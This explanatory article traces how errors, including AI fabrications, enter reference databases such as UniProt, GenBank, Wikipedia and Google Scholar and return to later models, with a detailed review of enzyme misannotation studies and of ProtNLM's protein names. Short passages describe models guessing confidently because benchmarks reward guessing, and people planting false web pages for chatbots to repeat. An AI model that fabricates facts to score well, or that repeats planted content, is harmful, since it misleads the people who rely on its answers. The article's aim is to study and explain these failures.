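# AI-generated errors in reference databases and their return to later AI models

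## How an automated error becomes a reference record and returns to a model

A reference database is a collection of records that people and programs consult as settled fact. Examples include UniProt, where each record describes a protein and its functions; Wikipedia, where each record is an article; and Google Scholar, a search index where each record describes an academic paper. These databases are useful because people can look up a fact, such as the depth of a lake, without measuring it again. But when people trust a record without checking it, they can also spread its errors widely.

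AI models now write some of these records and also draw on them. Developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on huge amounts of text that include encyclopedias and open-access papers. Many chatbots also look up web pages while they answer. An error that a model puts into a reference database can therefore reach a later model, which repeats it, perhaps in another database, creating a feedback loop. Biology had a version of this loop before chatbots existed. *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network* (Goudey, Geard and colleagues, 2022) describes how programs label a new gene or protein by copying the label of a similar one in a database. The new record then serves as a source for later ones, so a wrong label, or misannotation, spreads the same way as a correct one.

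### Archives and curated collections

How easily an error enters a database depends on who may add or change records and who checks them. The International Nucleotide Sequence Database Collaboration (INSDC), which joins the American database GenBank with partners in Europe and Japan, is an archive of DNA sequences that keeps what people send it. Its staff check the format and some internal consistency, such as whether a stretch of DNA translates properly into the protein that the submitter claims for it. Beyond that, INSDC policy makes the submitting author responsible for accuracy. The databases may drop an erroneous record from their next release, but anyone can still retrieve it by its accession number, a permanent identifier. The archive works this way because its purpose is to preserve the scientific record, mistakes included, and a researcher checking an old paper needs the sequence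 as it stood at the time.

In a curated collection, people with relevant expertise check and correct the records. For RefSeq, for example, NCBI, the American center that runs GenBank, examines submitted genomes and makes its own versions of those that pass. Because NCBI owns these copies, it can remove contaminated sequence and update the labels, whereas only the submitter can correct a record in the GenBank archive, as Goudey and colleagues point out. Records in Swiss-Prot, the hand-reviewed part of UniProt, need strong experimental evidence. The same website also serves the other part of UniProt, TrEMBL, which programs fill automatically from the archives and other sources without such review.

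Wikipedia and Google Scholar fit neither description well. Wikipedia lets almost anyone write and relies on volunteers to check, often afterwards. Google Scholar gets most of its records from software that crawls websites and extracts bibliographic details. Google Scholar's *Search Help* explains that results marked "[citation]" are works that other papers cite but that the software has not found online. This is useful for a book from 1950 that nobody has digitized, but it also means that a nonexistent paper can acquire an entry once somebody cites it.

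### How a model produces a false record

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts text well. Prediction works where there is a pattern, as in spelling, so models seldom misspell words. But a model cannot work out a person's birthday from other birthdays, because they follow no pattern. If that birthday appears in the training text once or never, a wrong date fits the sentence as well as the true one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derive a lower bound on such errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model with no further training should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound assumes error-free training text, so clean data alone would not eliminate these mistakes.

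A model could still answer "I don't know", and developers do further training partly to encourage that. Kalai and colleagues attribute the guessing that persists to the tests used to evaluate models. Most of these tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it, and developers who tune models to do well on such tests end up with models that guess. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes another mechanism, found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, but a familiar name switches that default off. When the name is familiar but nothing else about the person is, the default still switches off and the model gives a plausible but untrue answer. Such an answer is a fabrication (more commonly called a "hallucination"), meaning a model-produced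 statement, name or reference that corresponds to nothing real.

Suppose there is a small lake called Lake Ormsund. A volunteer who is filling gaps in an open gazetteer, a database of places, asks a chatbot how deep it is. The model's training text mentioned the lake a few times but never gave its depth. The chatbot answers "214 meters" and cites E. Varnholt, *Soundings in Lake Ormsund*, 1987. The lake is actually shallow and the book does not exist, but the volunteer enters the depth and the citation in the gazetteer.

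The new record has a name, coordinates, a depth in meters and a reference with author and year. A program that checks only whether the depth is a number and the source field is filled in will pass it. A human reader won't notice anything wrong either, because the model learned the form of such entries from a great many true ones and reproduces it well. The record even appears to have provenance, which is stored information on where a statement came from and how someone established it. Information about uncertainty is also often lost when a record enters a database. Goudey and colleagues note that programs that label proteins frequently calculate how confident they are, but the databases rarely store the figure, so a near-certain label and a weak guess look alike. To tell the Ormsund record from a true one, somebody has to look for the book or measure the lake's depth.

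### The stages of the loop and the evidence for each

The loop has five stages: a model produces an error, a reference source includes it, other sources copy it, a later model ingests it, and that model repeats it. Each stage needs its own evidence, and it is easy to mistake proof of one stage for proof of the whole loop.

**Production.** The chatbot writes "214 meters". A saved conversation, a field in the record naming the program, or a credible admission by the volunteer would prove that it did. Without any of these, failing to find Varnholt's book justifies little more than suspicion, because people garble references too. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) account for this by using the rate of untraceable references before chatbots as a baseline and counting only the excess. This method can show that models are adding false references to a literature,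 but not that a model produced any particular one.

At the admission stage, the gazetteer accepts the entry. This is usually the easiest stage to document because most databases keep dates and many keep every version of a record. The history shows when the text was added and through which account, but not necessarily who or what wrote it.

**Copying.** An encyclopedia and a travel site copy the lake's depth from the gazetteer. A preprint on glacial lakes cites Varnholt, and Google Scholar generates a "[citation]" entry for the book. The next author checks the reference by searching for Varnholt, finds the entry and cites the book. Zhao and colleagues describe how invented references appear as standalone entries in the same indexes that people use to verify references. Several sources now appear to corroborate one another about Lake Ormsund, although their claims all trace back to one chat.

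The best evidence of copying is a stored link from the copy to its source. Without one, a shared oddity can serve as evidence. Goudey and colleagues describe 99 protein records that contained the misspelling "Putaitve" for "Putative". The proteins were related, and copying by automated tools explains the pattern far better than dozens of people making the same typo. The nonexistent Varnholt is also excellent evidence, but a bare number such as 214 is weaker because two sources can arrive at the same number by chance. Missing links also make errors harder to correct. Closely tied databases typically update direct copies of a record automatically, but when a program has copied only a label, often nothing shows where it came from, so a correction at the source doesn't reach the copy.

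**Uptake.** A later model learns the false depth in training or finds it in a search. Uptake through training is the hardest stage to prove. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that proof requires knowing how the model would behave if it had never seen the text, and no outsider can retrain a commercial model to find out. They accept three kinds of proof: a long passage that the model reproduces word for word, a statistical watermark that the owner worked into the text before publishing it, and a canary, which is a random string planted in the text. If the gazetteer's editors had attached to the Ormsund record a code drawn at random from a million possibilities, they could later test whether the model rates that code as more probable than all the others. If the model never trained on the record, the chance of this is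 at most one in a million. In general, the chance that the code ranks among the top *k* of *N* candidates is at most *k*/*N*. But the canary has to be planted before training, and few databases include one.

When a developer makes its training data public, investigators can search it. *OLMoTrace* (2025) does this for the OLMo models of the research institute Ai2 by finding word-for-word matches between their output and the full training text. A match shows that the model could have learned the words from that document, but not whether its answer depended on it. Retrieval is far easier to establish because the chatbot may link to the page it used, and an investigator who controls the page can change the number and ask again.

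**Repetition.** Someone asks the later model about Lake Ormsund and gets "214 meters". A saved answer shows that the model gave the wrong figure, but the model may not have got it from the reference record, because different models often make the same mistake independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models on one multiple-choice leaderboard both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against a third by chance. Similarly, *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) found that about 55% of the module names that models invented for the programming language Rust came from more than one model.

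A fairly easy control is to ask the same question, with web search switched off, of a model whose training data end before the record appeared. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has a knowledge cutoff of April 30, 2026. If the Ormsund record was posted in June 2026 and this model still gives 214 meters, the record cannot be the reason. If only models with later cutoffs give the figure, and they also mention Varnholt, the case for the loop is strong.

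### Two routes back: training and retrieval

Training uses text to change the model's parameters, after which the text is no longer needed, while retrieval leaves the parameters unchanged. The survey *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026) describes the usual retrieval design, in which software converts a collection of documents into lists of numbers that represent their content and stores these in a searchable index. When a question comes in, the software finds matching documents and gives them to the model along with the question.

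Errors reach models fastest through retrieval. BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a page on a personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place. Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours, Germain says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Errors take months to reach models through training. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* came out on June 9, 2026 with training data up to January, and *Claude Fable 5.1* came out on September 1 with data up to June. The delay has shrunk to a few months, which leaves editors less time to catch a false record before a model is trained on it.

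*To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) notes that knowledge in a model's parameters is expensive to update and difficult to trace to a source, whereas a developer can update a retrieval collection without changing the model. The privacy organization noyb, which filed complaints against OpenAI, reports in *AI hallucinations* (2025) that OpenAI said it could not correct a public figure's wrong date of birth and could only block the information on certain prompts. In another case, ChatGPT falsely described a Norwegian man as the murderer of his own children. It stopped doing so when it began to search the web for information about people, though noyb warns that the false data may remain in the model. noyb is a party to the dispute, but its warning is reasonable because a good search result can hide an error in the parameters without removing it, and the error may return when search is off.

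An error on the retrieval route lasts as long as some page carries it. Once the gazetteer is corrected, a chatbot that reads it will give the right depth, but the chatbot may equally well read the uncorrected travel site. Indexes are also slow to update. Google Scholar warns that corrections to existing records take six to nine months, often longer, and it cannot begin them until the owner of the source website has made the change.

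Retrieval can also sustain a loop without any model being retrained. Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, distinguishes this from model collapse, the decline of models trained on the output of earlier ones, and points out that an article can pass on a false claim without endorsing it. For example, an article might say that "some sources give the depth of Lake Ormsund as 214 meters, though this is disputed." That sentence is cautious and even accurate, but a model that later reads it may repeat the figure without the caveat.

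### Three kinds of error

The Ormsund record began as an accidental fabrication. The model made up the depth, and the volunteer acted in good faith. The same wrong depth could have arisen in two other ways.

Suppose that a real survey printed the depth as 21.4 meters and the scanner lost the decimal point. A model that then answers "214 meters" is repeating its source faithfully. This is a human or scanning error, and AI is involved only at the later stages. The printed page proves where the error began, and correcting the digital copy at least stops that copy from supplying the wrong figure. Or suppose that the owner of a diving school by the lake wrote "214 meters" on a website for chatbots to find, to make the lake sound impressive. That is a planted falsehood, like the hot-dog ranking, because the owner intended to mislead, whether or not a chatbot wrote the page. The evidence of intent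 is a confession, a motive or a trail of coordinated edits.

These kinds of error call for different responses. A fabrication has no original to restore, so the useful check is whether the book, person or protein exists. This check would catch Varnholt but miss the scanning error, because its source is real. Someone who plants a falsehood may put it back after an editor deletes it, or create more pages to support it. The kinds can also combine. A model that reads the diving school's page might invent a survey vessel and a date, and later copies could then include both the planted number and the fabricated history.

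## Wrong enzyme functions copied through protein databases

Programs have been copying labels from one protein record to another since the 1990s, long enough for biologists to check many of the results. Most of these checks concern enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in living things. Enzymes make a good test case because their jobs are precisely defined, and a laboratory can often find out whether a protein turns one particular molecule into another.

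### What an enzyme label means and how programs copy it

The usual label for an enzyme's job is an Enzyme Commission (EC) number, which has four parts that run from general to specific. *Comprehensive annotation of the enzymes of Drosophila melanogaster* uses 2.7.1.11 as an example. The 2 means a transferase, an enzyme that moves a chemical group from one molecule to another. The 7 narrows this to groups that contain phosphorus, and the 1 to transfers onto an alcohol group. The full number identifies 6-phosphofructokinase, which helps cells break down sugar. A curator who knows only the broad type of reaction can put dashes in the remaining places, as in 2.7.-.-.

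Few of these numbers come from experiments on the protein itself. Pop, Attwood and colleagues (2025), in *Biological databases in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, cite a 2017 count in which only about 7,000 of 214,000 UniProt proteins with EC numbers had numbers based on experimental evidence. Programs assigned the rest, mostly by copying labels between similar proteins, a method called annotation transfer.

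A protein is a chain of amino acids, which a database stores as a string of letters. *Probabilistic annotation of protein sequences based on functional classifications* (Levy, Ouzounis and colleagues, 2005) divides annotation transfer into two steps. First, a search program such as BLAST compares a new protein's string with those already in the database and lists similar ones, with a score for each. Then the annotation software picks one or more proteins from the list, often simply the highest-scoring one, and copies the label to the new protein.

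Copying an enzyme's function from its best match can be very accurate under favorable conditions. Levy and colleagues took 28,088 enzymes with known EC numbers, predicted each number from the enzyme's best match among the others, and got 126 wrong (0.45%). But they treated the existing labels as correct and left out very small classes, so nearly every enzyme had close relatives with the same function. In an ordinary database, the best match may have a different function, or its label may already be wrong.

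Similar proteins can do different things because of how new enzymes evolve. A genome sometimes ends up with two copies of a gene, and one copy can keep doing the old job while the other accumulates changes and takes on a new one. De Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025) explain in *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions* that a difference of a few amino acids can change which molecule an enzyme binds or what it does to that molecule. The rest of the chain may stay much the same, so an overall similarity score can easily miss the few positions that matter.

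Biologists therefore distinguish two levels of relatedness. The members of an enzyme family all carry out the same reaction in the same way. A superfamily is a group of related families that share some of their chemistry but carry out different reactions. The enolase superfamily, for example, includes mandelate racemases and fuconate dehydratases. If a program copies a label from an enzyme in one of these families to an enzyme in the other, the new record will be wrong but look plausible.

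### A count of 7,255 labels

To measure how often this happens, Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, checked 7,255 sequences labeled as members of 37 enzyme families from six superfamilies. They chose families that biochemists had already studied in detail, so they knew what a genuine member looks like. The sequences came from the February 2006 versions of four databases: the hand-reviewed Swiss-Prot, the automatically labeled TrEMBL, the protein collection GenBank NR, and KEGG, a database of metabolic pathways.

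Each sequence had to pass four steps. It had to match the known sequence patterns of the superfamily, and then those of the specific family on its label. Next, it had to contain the amino acids that the reaction requires. Finally, the team scored it against a statistical profile of the family, which describes how likely each amino acid is at each position. The score had to reach a cutoff based on the lowest score among the family's proven members. If a sequence failed any step, its label counted as a misannotation, whether the label was false or only more specific than the evidence supported.

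Outside Swiss-Prot, the average error rate by superfamily ranged from about 5% for the terpene cyclases to 63% for the haloacid dehalogenases. In ten of the 37 families, more than 80% of the labels were wrong in at least one database. Error rates could also differ widely between families in the same superfamily. In NR, 90% of the proteins labeled "mandelate racemase" failed, but none of those labeled "fuconate dehydratase" did.

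NR, TrEMBL and KEGG mostly had similar error rates, such as 24%, 22% and 22% for the enolase superfamily. Similar rates would be expected because these databases share many identical sequences with identical labels. A researcher who finds the same label in all three therefore learns little more than from finding it in one. Swiss-Prot had much lower error rates, averaging at or near 0% in four of the six superfamilies, although a few of its families had high rates.

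About 85% of the errors in NR were labels that were too specific. They named an exact reaction when the evidence only placed the protein in a superfamily or near a family. In one such case, a protein labeled "mandelate racemase" did not match that family's profile. It scored well as a fuconate dehydratase and had all the amino acids needed for that reaction. Eleven other proteins in NR closely resembled it and had the same wrong label. The remaining 15% of errors involved proteins that either did not belong to the superfamily or lacked an essential amino acid.

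Some labels became false claims when databases left out the word "domain". In Pfam, a database of protein domains (the separate structural units that make up proteins), the name "mandelate racemase/muconate lactonizing enzyme" describes a domain found in many enzymes with different jobs. Other databases used the name without the word "domain" and without citing Pfam, so a reader would think that the protein performs both reactions, which no enzyme in the superfamily does. Schnoes and colleagues did not include this confusion in their error rates because it fell outside their four steps.

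They recommend labeling a protein only as precisely as the evidence allows, even if that means naming only its superfamily. This makes databases less informative. By April 2025, according to *EnzymeHunter*, 16.5% of the nearly 280,000 reviewed enzymes in UniProt lacked a complete functional label. Such gaps are a nuisance for anyone modeling a cell's chemistry, but they are better than unsupported specific labels, because researchers can see a gap but have no reason to question a specific label.

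The error rate also rose over time. Schnoes and colleagues sorted the NR sequences by year of deposit and found that almost none of those from 1993 were misannotated, compared with about 40% of those from 2005.

Outside evidence largely supported their method. A literature search contradicted only six of 1,155 sequences that they had judged misannotated, and the method had correctly classified 26 of 27 proteins that laboratories characterized after the initial analysis. Looser cutoffs lowered the error rates somewhat but left most classifications unchanged. The method was rather strict in one respect, because the team ignored words such as "putative" and "probable" and so counted tentative labels the same as confident ones. The families were also harder than average to annotate, because each had relatives with different functions, so the percentages shouldn't be read as error rates for whole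 databases.

*Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations* cites a 2005 study that found errors in 33% to 43% of Swiss-Prot annotations. That study examined five types of annotation, so it may not conflict with the good result for Swiss-Prot, but it suggests that a record can name the right enzyme and still be wrong about something else.

### A soybean protein with another enzyme's name

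One of the misannotated proteins that Schnoes and colleagues describe comes from soybean (GenBank accession number CAA48717). It was labeled "lactoylglutathione lyase", another name for glyoxalase I. That enzyme uses a small molecule called glutathione to help cells dispose of methylglyoxal, a toxic by-product of sugar breakdown.

The protein failed the first step because it did not match the superfamily that includes glyoxalase I, or any other superfamily or family for which the team had a profile. A Pfam search then found strong matches to both domains of glutathione transferase, an enzyme that attaches glutathione to other molecules. Glyoxalase I also works with glutathione but carries out a different reaction.

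The team then found a laboratory study from 2000 that had identified the genuine soybean glyoxalase I, which comes from a different gene, and shown that the mislabeled protein is a glutathione transferase. The databases still had the old label when Schnoes and colleagues downloaded them more than five years later. The corresponding Swiss-Prot record, P46417, was also wrong, despite expert review.

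### Laboratory tests of a single enzyme class

In *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation* (2021), Rembeza and Engqvist made the proteins and tested them, whereas Schnoes and colleagues had judged proteins by their sequences. They chose EC 1.1.3.15, a class of enzymes that use oxygen to convert acids such as glycolate and lactate. In 2017, the enzyme database BRENDA listed 1,058 different sequences in this class, but only 17 had experimental support. Fourteen of the 17 came from organisms such as plants and animals, while over 90% of the class came from bacteria. For 79% of the sequences, fewer than a quarter of the amino acids matched those of the nearest enzyme with experimental support.

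Rembeza and Engqvist selected 122 sequences from across the class, had the genes synthesized, and put them into the bacterium *E. coli* to produce the proteins. They could test only the 65 proteins that came out soluble. They gave each one six different acids and checked for hydrogen peroxide, which a true member of the class releases.

All known members of the class share a particular domain. Of the 24 tested proteins that had this domain, 14 worked as labeled. The other 41 tested proteins lacked it. Six of these acted on a single acid, L-2-hydroxyglutarate, and are probably dehydrogenases, enzymes that pass electrons to something other than oxygen. The rest were inactive or showed no consistent preference. Further tests confirmed four alternative activities among the mislabeled proteins, all of them dehydrogenase activities.

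Because 78% of the proteins in the class lacked the usual domain, Rembeza and Engqvist conclude that at least 78% of its labels were wrong. They tested only some of these proteins, and an inactive one may simply have folded badly in the laboratory. But besides lacking the domain, these proteins barely resemble the known enzymes, and the tested ones did not behave as their labels predicted, which also supports the conclusion. Most of the proteins in the class did not even belong to the right superfamily, so the errors were cruder than most of those in the 2009 study, where most wrong labels at least had the superfamily right.

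By 2019, BRENDA listed 1,659 sequences in the class, but the number with the usual domain had fallen by 11. Nearly all the added sequences resembled the mislabeled ones, and the estimated error rate had risen to 87%. *Annotating the microbial dark matter with HiFi-NN* reports a later check with a neural network that predicts EC numbers. For 86% of the 2017 sequences and 90% of the 2019 ones, the network did not assign the expected number. This agrees with the laboratory result but adds only modest support, because such a program can also miss a correct label.

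Rembeza and Engqvist then looked at all of BRENDA, which had about 5.3 million sequences after they merged near-duplicates. Nearly 18% of these shared less than a quarter of their amino acids with the closest characterized enzyme in their own EC class, and a similar proportion lacked the domains of the characterized enzymes. Among lipases, which manufacturers use in detergents, more than half of the sequences fell below the 25% threshold, even though the class had 141 characterized members.

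The 18% is a warning sign rather than a measured error rate. The true rate could be lower, because two unrelated proteins can correctly share an EC number, which describes a reaction, and because BRENDA may have missed some of the experiments. It could also be higher, because the test can't detect errors where a protein closely resembles a known enzyme but has a slightly different function, which was the most common type of error in the 2009 study.

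### A newer measurement from bacterial genomes

The most recent figures come from BioCyc, a collection of databases about the genes and metabolism of individual organisms. BioCyc starts with the automated labels in RefSeq, and for selected organisms its curators then compare these with published experiments. *Assessment of the impact of manual curation in BioCyc* (Caspi, Wilson-Mortier and colleagues, 2026) examined the curators' changes to ten bacterial genomes. The curators had renamed 6,753 of 26,126 proteins, about a quarter.

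Many of the new names differed from the old ones only in style, so Caspi and colleagues reviewed 1,907 of the changes by hand. From these they estimate that, on average, 13% of the proteins in a genome received a name that changed the stated function. The figure ranged from 5.3% in a strain of *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, which another laboratory had already curated, to 22.7% in a strain of *Staphylococcus aureus*.

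This figure is not quite an error rate either, because some of the changes replaced "hypothetical protein" with a function, or a general description with a more specific one. The old labels in those cases were incomplete rather than false. But the curators could correct a label only if somebody had published relevant evidence about the protein, and for most proteins nobody has, so the unchanged labels are not necessarily right.

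Researchers disagree about how much harm these errors do. Pop and colleagues think the overall effect on computational biology has probably been limited, because errors may cancel out or be outweighed by good data, and because careful researchers run follow-up experiments. They add that such experiments are expensive and that few people have tried to measure the errors systematically. Caspi and colleagues describe an error that spread into numerous research projects. Almost all databases listed a group of enzymes as ureidoglycolate hydrolase, which releases ammonia, when they are ureidoglycolate lyase, which releases urea.

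### Evidence that the labels were copied

A high error rate does not prove that errors were copied between records, because programs could also make similar mistakes independently. To look for copying, Schnoes and colleagues drew a network of similar NR proteins and added the sequences year by year. Proteins mislabeled early often gained similar neighbors in later years with the same wrong label. The researchers describe copying as a possible explanation, because NR does not record how each protein got its label.

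The misspelling "Putaitve", which automated tools copied across 99 protein records, is better evidence. Promponas, Iliopoulos and Ouzounis (2015), in *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction*, found that 62 of the 99 proteins fell into eight groups with similar sequences. But six of those groups came from a single genome project, so much of the copying may have happened within one team's work rather than between databases. The typo was harmless, but the tools would also have copied a wrong function in the same text.

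Promponas and colleagues also trace a more serious error to May 2010, when a database released a record for a protein from the fungus *Metarhizium acridum*. The record describes a fusion of Nup75, which belongs to the pores of the cell nucleus, and aconitase, an enzyme involved in energy metabolism. Promponas and colleagues found no support for the aconitase part in the sequencing data, and they blame such fusions mainly on mistakes in assembling a genome from short fragments. Between November 2012 and April 2014, four Nup75 proteins from other fungi entered the databases labeled as aconitases, although they do not appear to be related to aconitase. Presumably, programs matched these proteins to the Nup75 half of the first record and copied the name of the other half.

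*On Patterns and Re-Use in Bioinformatics Databases* (2017) reports that the reuse of annotation text is common within many databases and detectable between them. It also describes patterns of reuse that earlier work had linked to spreading errors. Most copied text is presumably correct, which is why databases rely on copying.

### Why the errors last

Schnoes and colleagues rechecked a random sample of 111 of the 1,112 misannotated NR sequences to see whether anyone had corrected them since the download. The label was unchanged in 96% of cases. Three labels had been corrected, and one protein no longer had a functional label. Promponas and colleagues reported serious errors that had been spreading for almost twenty years.

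Only submitters can correct records in an archive such as GenBank, and they may have changed fields or retired. A genome project that deposited thousands of automatic labels also has little reason to revisit one of them. Another researcher can publish the correct function, as happened with the soybean protein, but this doesn't change the record.

Even a submitter who is willing to correct a record can fix only some of the resulting errors. Goudey and colleagues describe how one GenBank submission can lead to further records in RefSeq, TrEMBL and other databases, so correcting an error fully may require changes in several databases at once. BRENDA, in turn, imports its predicted labels from UniProt. Labels that programs copied without recording the source are even harder to find.

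The provenance that databases do record may be too coarse to help. *On Patterns and Re-Use in Bioinformatics Databases* points out that references usually apply to a whole record, which may contain many separate statements. A curator who learns that one source was wrong can't tell which of the statements came from it. *Can Inferred Provenance and Its Visualisation Be Used to Detect Erroneous Annotation?* notes that even the date of an annotation's last update is not always apparent. The paper therefore explores whether the missing provenance can be inferred and used to find errors in UniProt.

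New experimental results do not automatically reach the databases. Rembeza and Engqvist confirmed four alternative activities and, for each one, found earlier papers on related proteins with the same activity. Only one of those papers had led UniProt to relabel a protein. The others had not entered the databases as experimental evidence, so annotation programs had no correct example to copy.

### A simple model of copying

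A simple calculation, which does not describe any actual database, shows how an accurate copying method can still fill a database with errors. Suppose a share *v* of new records get their labels from experiments that are never wrong. For each of the other new records, a program copies the label of an existing record picked at random. If that label is correct, the copy is still wrong with probability *a*, for instance because the new protein has a different function. If that label is wrong, so is the copy. Suppose also that nobody corrects errors.

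Let *e* be the share of existing records that are wrong. The chance that the next record is wrong is then

(1 − *v*) × (*e* + (1 − *e*)*a*).

Here, 1 − *v* is the chance that the record is a copy. The second part adds the chance *e* of copying a wrong label to the chance (1 − *e*)*a* of picking a correct label and misapplying it. The overall error share stops changing when new records are wrong exactly as often as existing ones. Setting the expression equal to *e* and solving gives the long-run error share:

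*e* = (1 − *v*)*a* / (*v* + (1 − *v*)*a*).

If 5% of copies of correct labels go wrong and 1% of new records come from experiments, 83% of the database is wrong in the long run. If 10% of new records come from experiments, 31% is wrong. The long-run share of wrong records depends on the ratio of new copying mistakes, (1 − *v*)*a*, to new experiments, *v*. When the two are equal, half of the records end up wrong. Even the 0.45% error rate from the test by Levy and colleagues would eventually make 31% of the records wrong if only 1% of new records came from experiments.

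The long run is very long, however, because the early correct records remain in the database and programs keep copying them. If a large database starts with only correct records and grows by a factor of *G*, its error share is approximately the long-run value times 1 − *G*^−(*v* + (1 − *v*)*a*). With *a* = 0.05, this gives:

| Growth of the database | 1% from experiments | 10% from experiments |
|---|---|---|
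| 1,000-fold | 28% wrong | 20% wrong |
| 1,000,000-fold | 47% wrong | 27% wrong |
| Long run | 83% wrong | 31% wrong |

Experiments therefore reduce the error share less at first than in the long run. After thousandfold growth, ten times as many experiments have lowered it only from 28% to 20%.

In *Percolation of annotation errors through hierarchically structured protein sequence databases*, Gilks, Audit and colleagues (2005) extend their 2002 probabilistic model of chains of misannotation, in which one wrong label gives rise to the next. Their model is more realistic than the simple one above because labels are copied from similar proteins rather than from a record picked at random. Copying between similar proteins concentrates errors in particular families instead of spreading them evenly over the database, which fits the gap between 0% and 90% within the enolase superfamily.

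The simple model's assumption that nobody ever corrects an error is close to the truth, since 96% of the sampled errors were still in place. The assumption that experiments are never wrong is too generous. Rembeza and Engqvist suspect that part of the trouble in EC 1.1.3.15 began when the researchers who discovered L-2-hydroxyglutarate dehydrogenase mistook it for an oxidase. The share of proteins with experimental evidence has also been falling as sequencing gets cheaper, rather than staying constant as in the model, and this pushes the error share up.

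Gilks and colleagues modeled a simple database in 2002 and, in 2005, a hierarchy whose levels can differ in quality. If programs in the simple model copied only from a reviewed upper level in which every label was correct, a bad copy could never become a source for other records, and the error share would stay at (1 − *v*)*a*, or about 5%, instead of climbing toward 83%. The gain would be smaller in practice because reviewed records are scarce. The closest one would often be a more distant relative of the new protein, so copying from it would produce an error more than 5% of the time.

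## Protein names written by neural networks in UniProt

When annotation transfer finds no labeled relative to copy from, the new record gets the name "uncharacterized protein". In 2022, more than 50 million of the roughly 200 million proteins in UniProt had that name, according to *Natural language processing for rapid protein annotation*, an announcement by EMBL-EBI, the European institute that helps run the database. That October, UniProt began replacing most of these placeholders with names written by a neural network.

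### How ProtNLM names a protein

The network, ProtNLM, came from Google Research. In UniProt's *How artificial intelligence can help us annotate protein names* (2022), the Google researcher Andreea Gane compares it to a translation program, with a string of amino acids as the original sentence and an English name as its translation.

Levy Karin and Steinegger (2025), in *Cutting-edge deep-learning based tools for metagenomic research*, describe two separately trained parts of ProtNLM. One learned to describe protein domains from Pfam, and the other learned to name whole proteins from about 232 million pairs of sequence and name in UniProt's release 2021_02. The developers removed or standardized names they considered unsuitable, but they used both Swiss-Prot and the much larger TrEMBL. Older programs had therefore written most of the names that ProtNLM learned from, and some of those names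 must have been misannotations of the kind that Schnoes and colleagues counted.

The developers tested ProtNLM on proteins that UniProt had added later. Its name exactly matched the one in the database in 57% of cases. Curators examined a sample of the rest, and the developers estimated from it that another 35% of all cases were correct and that the remaining 8% could be neither supported nor rejected. The combined 92% is not a measure of how often ProtNLM's new names are right. An exact match shows only that ProtNLM agrees with the database, whose own name may be wrong. The test proteins also already had names, whereas ProtNLM's real task was to name proteins that UniProt's other systems could not.

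The developers did check some of those harder proteins. ProtNLM had given the name Cas9, a DNA-cutting protein used in gene editing, to about 1,500 uncharacterized proteins. The developers predicted these proteins' three-dimensional structures and compared them with experimentally determined structures. Of the 100 proteins with the highest ProtNLM confidence scores, 68 matched Cas9 and 16 matched similar proteins from the same bacterial defense system. That is encouraging, but the other 16 matched neither, and Cas9 is among the best-studied proteins in biology.

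The score, between 0 and 1, is the model's estimate of how likely the name is for the given sequence. It is less reliable for unfamiliar proteins. *Genetic manipulation of Patescibacteria provides mechanistic insights into microbial dark matter* puts the accuracy of names scoring at least 0.5 at about 95% for proteins with close matches in UniRef50, a version of UniProt that groups similar sequences, but at only a little over 70% for proteins with none.

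ProtNLM produced names for 56 million uncharacterized proteins, and UniProt accepted 49 million of them. Nobody could review that many names one by one, but Bateman, Martin and colleagues (2022) report in *UniProt* that expert curators evaluated the model's descriptions and that Google used their feedback in later rounds of development.

### Names for families that nobody had studied

A similarity search can return no match, but ProtNLM always has a most likely name, even when that name is improbable. *Uncovering new families and folds in the natural protein universe* (Durairaj, Waterhouse and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to detect such poorly supported names without knowing what the proteins do. The model should give similar names to the members of a family it has learned to identify, whereas small differences between sequences may produce quite unrelated names if it has not learned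 to identify the family.

They grouped proteins by sequence similarity and picked out two kinds of group, each with at least 50 different proteins. In "dark" groups, annotations covered on average no more than 5% of a protein's length, and in "bright" groups at least 95%. They then measured the share of names in each group that were different from one another, which averaged 19% in dark groups and 10% in bright ones. The share of different individual words, which is less sensitive to small variations of the same name, averaged 7% in dark groups and 4% in bright ones.

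Most groups of both kinds had fairly consistent names. The worst group had 53 proteins with the same predicted fold but unrelated names, including "integrase", "dynein light chain", "NADH-quinone oxidoreductase subunit F" and "prophage protein". Neighboring genes supported "prophage protein", a general term for a protein from a virus that has inserted itself into a bacterium's DNA. Another group had 54 proteins, whose names included "transposase" and "acyl-CoA dehydrogenase". Their predicted structures resembled enzymes that cut DNA, and all of them had the same amino acids at the likely active site.

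Durairaj and colleagues found 290 dark groups, containing 37,211 proteins, in which more than 20% of the words in the names were different. That is less than 0.1% of the names ProtNLM had added, but it is a minimum rather than an error rate, because they looked only at groups with high-confidence predicted structures and their test would miss a family whose members all got the same wrong name. They are turning the 290 groups into Pfam families. Members of the two groups above now have the titles DUF6874 and DUF6946, where DUF stands for "domain of unknown function". These titles show which proteins belong together without assigning them a function.

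### Withdrawn names and surviving copies

UniProt changed its procedure quickly. From release 2022_05 it used an ensemble of several independently trained models, some of which also took the organism's name into account. "Capsid protein", for example, is a sensible name for a viral protein but probably wrong for a plant protein. Release 2023_01 raised the confidence threshold and added an automatic search for corroborating evidence. Durairaj and colleagues report that many of the fabricated names reverted to "uncharacterized protein". Neither they nor UniProt's own papers of 2022 and 2024 give the threshold's value.

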